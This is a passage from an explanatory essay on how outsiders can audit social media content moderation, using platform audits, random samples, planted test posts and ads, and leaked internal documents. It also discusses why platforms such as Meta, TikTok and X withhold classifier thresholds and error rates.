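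The audits were also less informative about some of the platforms under the most scrutiny. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission was still investigating both. X's auditors gave it a negative overall opinion because of such investigations, but they gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation. Yet Tessa and colleagues found that 99% of the records X submitted between July and October 2024 described purely manual decisions, with no delay after posting. A platform's public data can therefore be implausible even when its auditors give no negative opinion on any individual obligation.

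### Samples, planted tests and documents

Outsiders can also collect evidence without relying on a platform's own account. Suppose they want to know why death threats stay up.

Auditors could collect a random sample of all posts, label them, and check later which threats were still online. Tonneau and colleagues did this for hate speech on Twitter. A sample shows how much a platform misses, including posts nobody reported. It doesn't show whether the classifier gave a threat a low score, a reviewer dismissed it, or it was still waiting in a queue. The sample also has to be very large when violations are rare.

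Testers who plant their own posts or ads know what they submitted and when, and can vary one condition at a time. Suppose they plant 100 posts that clearly break a rule and report half of them. If the platform removes 45 of the 50 reported posts but only five of the others, its rules and reviewers work and its automated detection is weak. If it removes only five from each group, the replies to the reports help explain why so few reported posts were removed. A reply saying that the post follows the rules suggests a problem with the rules or the reviewer, while no reply suggests a problem with the review queue.

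Jeff Horwitz's scam ads on Meta were a small test of this kind. Meta's software blocked the one he placed without an agency, while those he placed through agencies ran for days. If the ads were otherwise similar, the most likely explanation is Meta's special treatment of agencies, since its software was able to recognise such an ad. A few ads can reveal a gap like this, but they are too few to estimate how many scams get through. A platform that stopped none of 20 test ads might still stop up to about 14% of similar ones.

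Planted tests have other weaknesses. A new account with no followers may attract more suspicion or less attention than an established one. Testers choose the examples, so the results don't represent what users normally see. Planting realistic threats could also frighten people. Ads are easier to test safely, because a tester can submit one for approval and withdraw it before it runs. But a good result for ads is weak evidence of how a platform handles ordinary posts, since YouTube's recall figures for the two are about as far apart as possible.

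Only internal documents are likely to show whether someone chose the outcome. Reuters found Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers and its limit on lost revenue in such documents. Auditors could not have discovered either by taking a sample or planting an ad.

Documents can also become public through courts and legislatures. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) describes subpoenas to ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about moderation. Its appendix (House Judiciary Committee, 2026) includes a TikTok disinformation report marked confidential. The committee's majority was looking for evidence that European law leads to censorship, and documents selected to support a case may leave out evidence against it. Leaks have the same problem. They are strong evidence that a rule or decision existed, but much weaker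 evidence of how often it mattered.

### Why platforms withhold thresholds and error rates

Publishing thresholds would give spammers and scammers little help, though the risk that they would exploit them is the best argument for secrecy. Someone who knew that the threshold was 0.95 and could see their post's score could adjust the post until it just passed, but users don't see their scores. Persistent scammers can already submit variations and see which ones survive. A platform could also publish the share of wrongful removals in each score range, or give its thresholds to a regulator in confidence.

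Some companies leave data out of their reports for legal reasons. TikTok omitted data on categories of content from its report to California's attorney general because a federal court had found that part of the state's law unconstitutional. The ruling limits what an American state can demand, but companies can still publish the data voluntarily. TikTok already publishes removals by category in the EU.

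Other companies cite practical limits. Snap says it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it used countries instead. Meta says in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that it couldn't always separate Facebook's data from those of its other services. These are fair reasons for not labelling every post, but a company could still measure errors by language on a few thousand labelled examples. Some companies already collect detailed error data for their own use. Microsoft, for example, tracks precision, recall, under-blocking and over-blocking for its search engine, Bing.

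Privacy is a stronger reason to keep the content itself out of a public database, since many removed posts contain personal details. Giving vetted researchers access under confidentiality rules would address much of this concern, and the DSA provides for it. Bellissens reports that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to data. TikTok has also declined to sign up to a voluntary measure that would let outside auditors confirm its reporting on the monetisation of disinformation, according to its filing under the EU's disinformation code.
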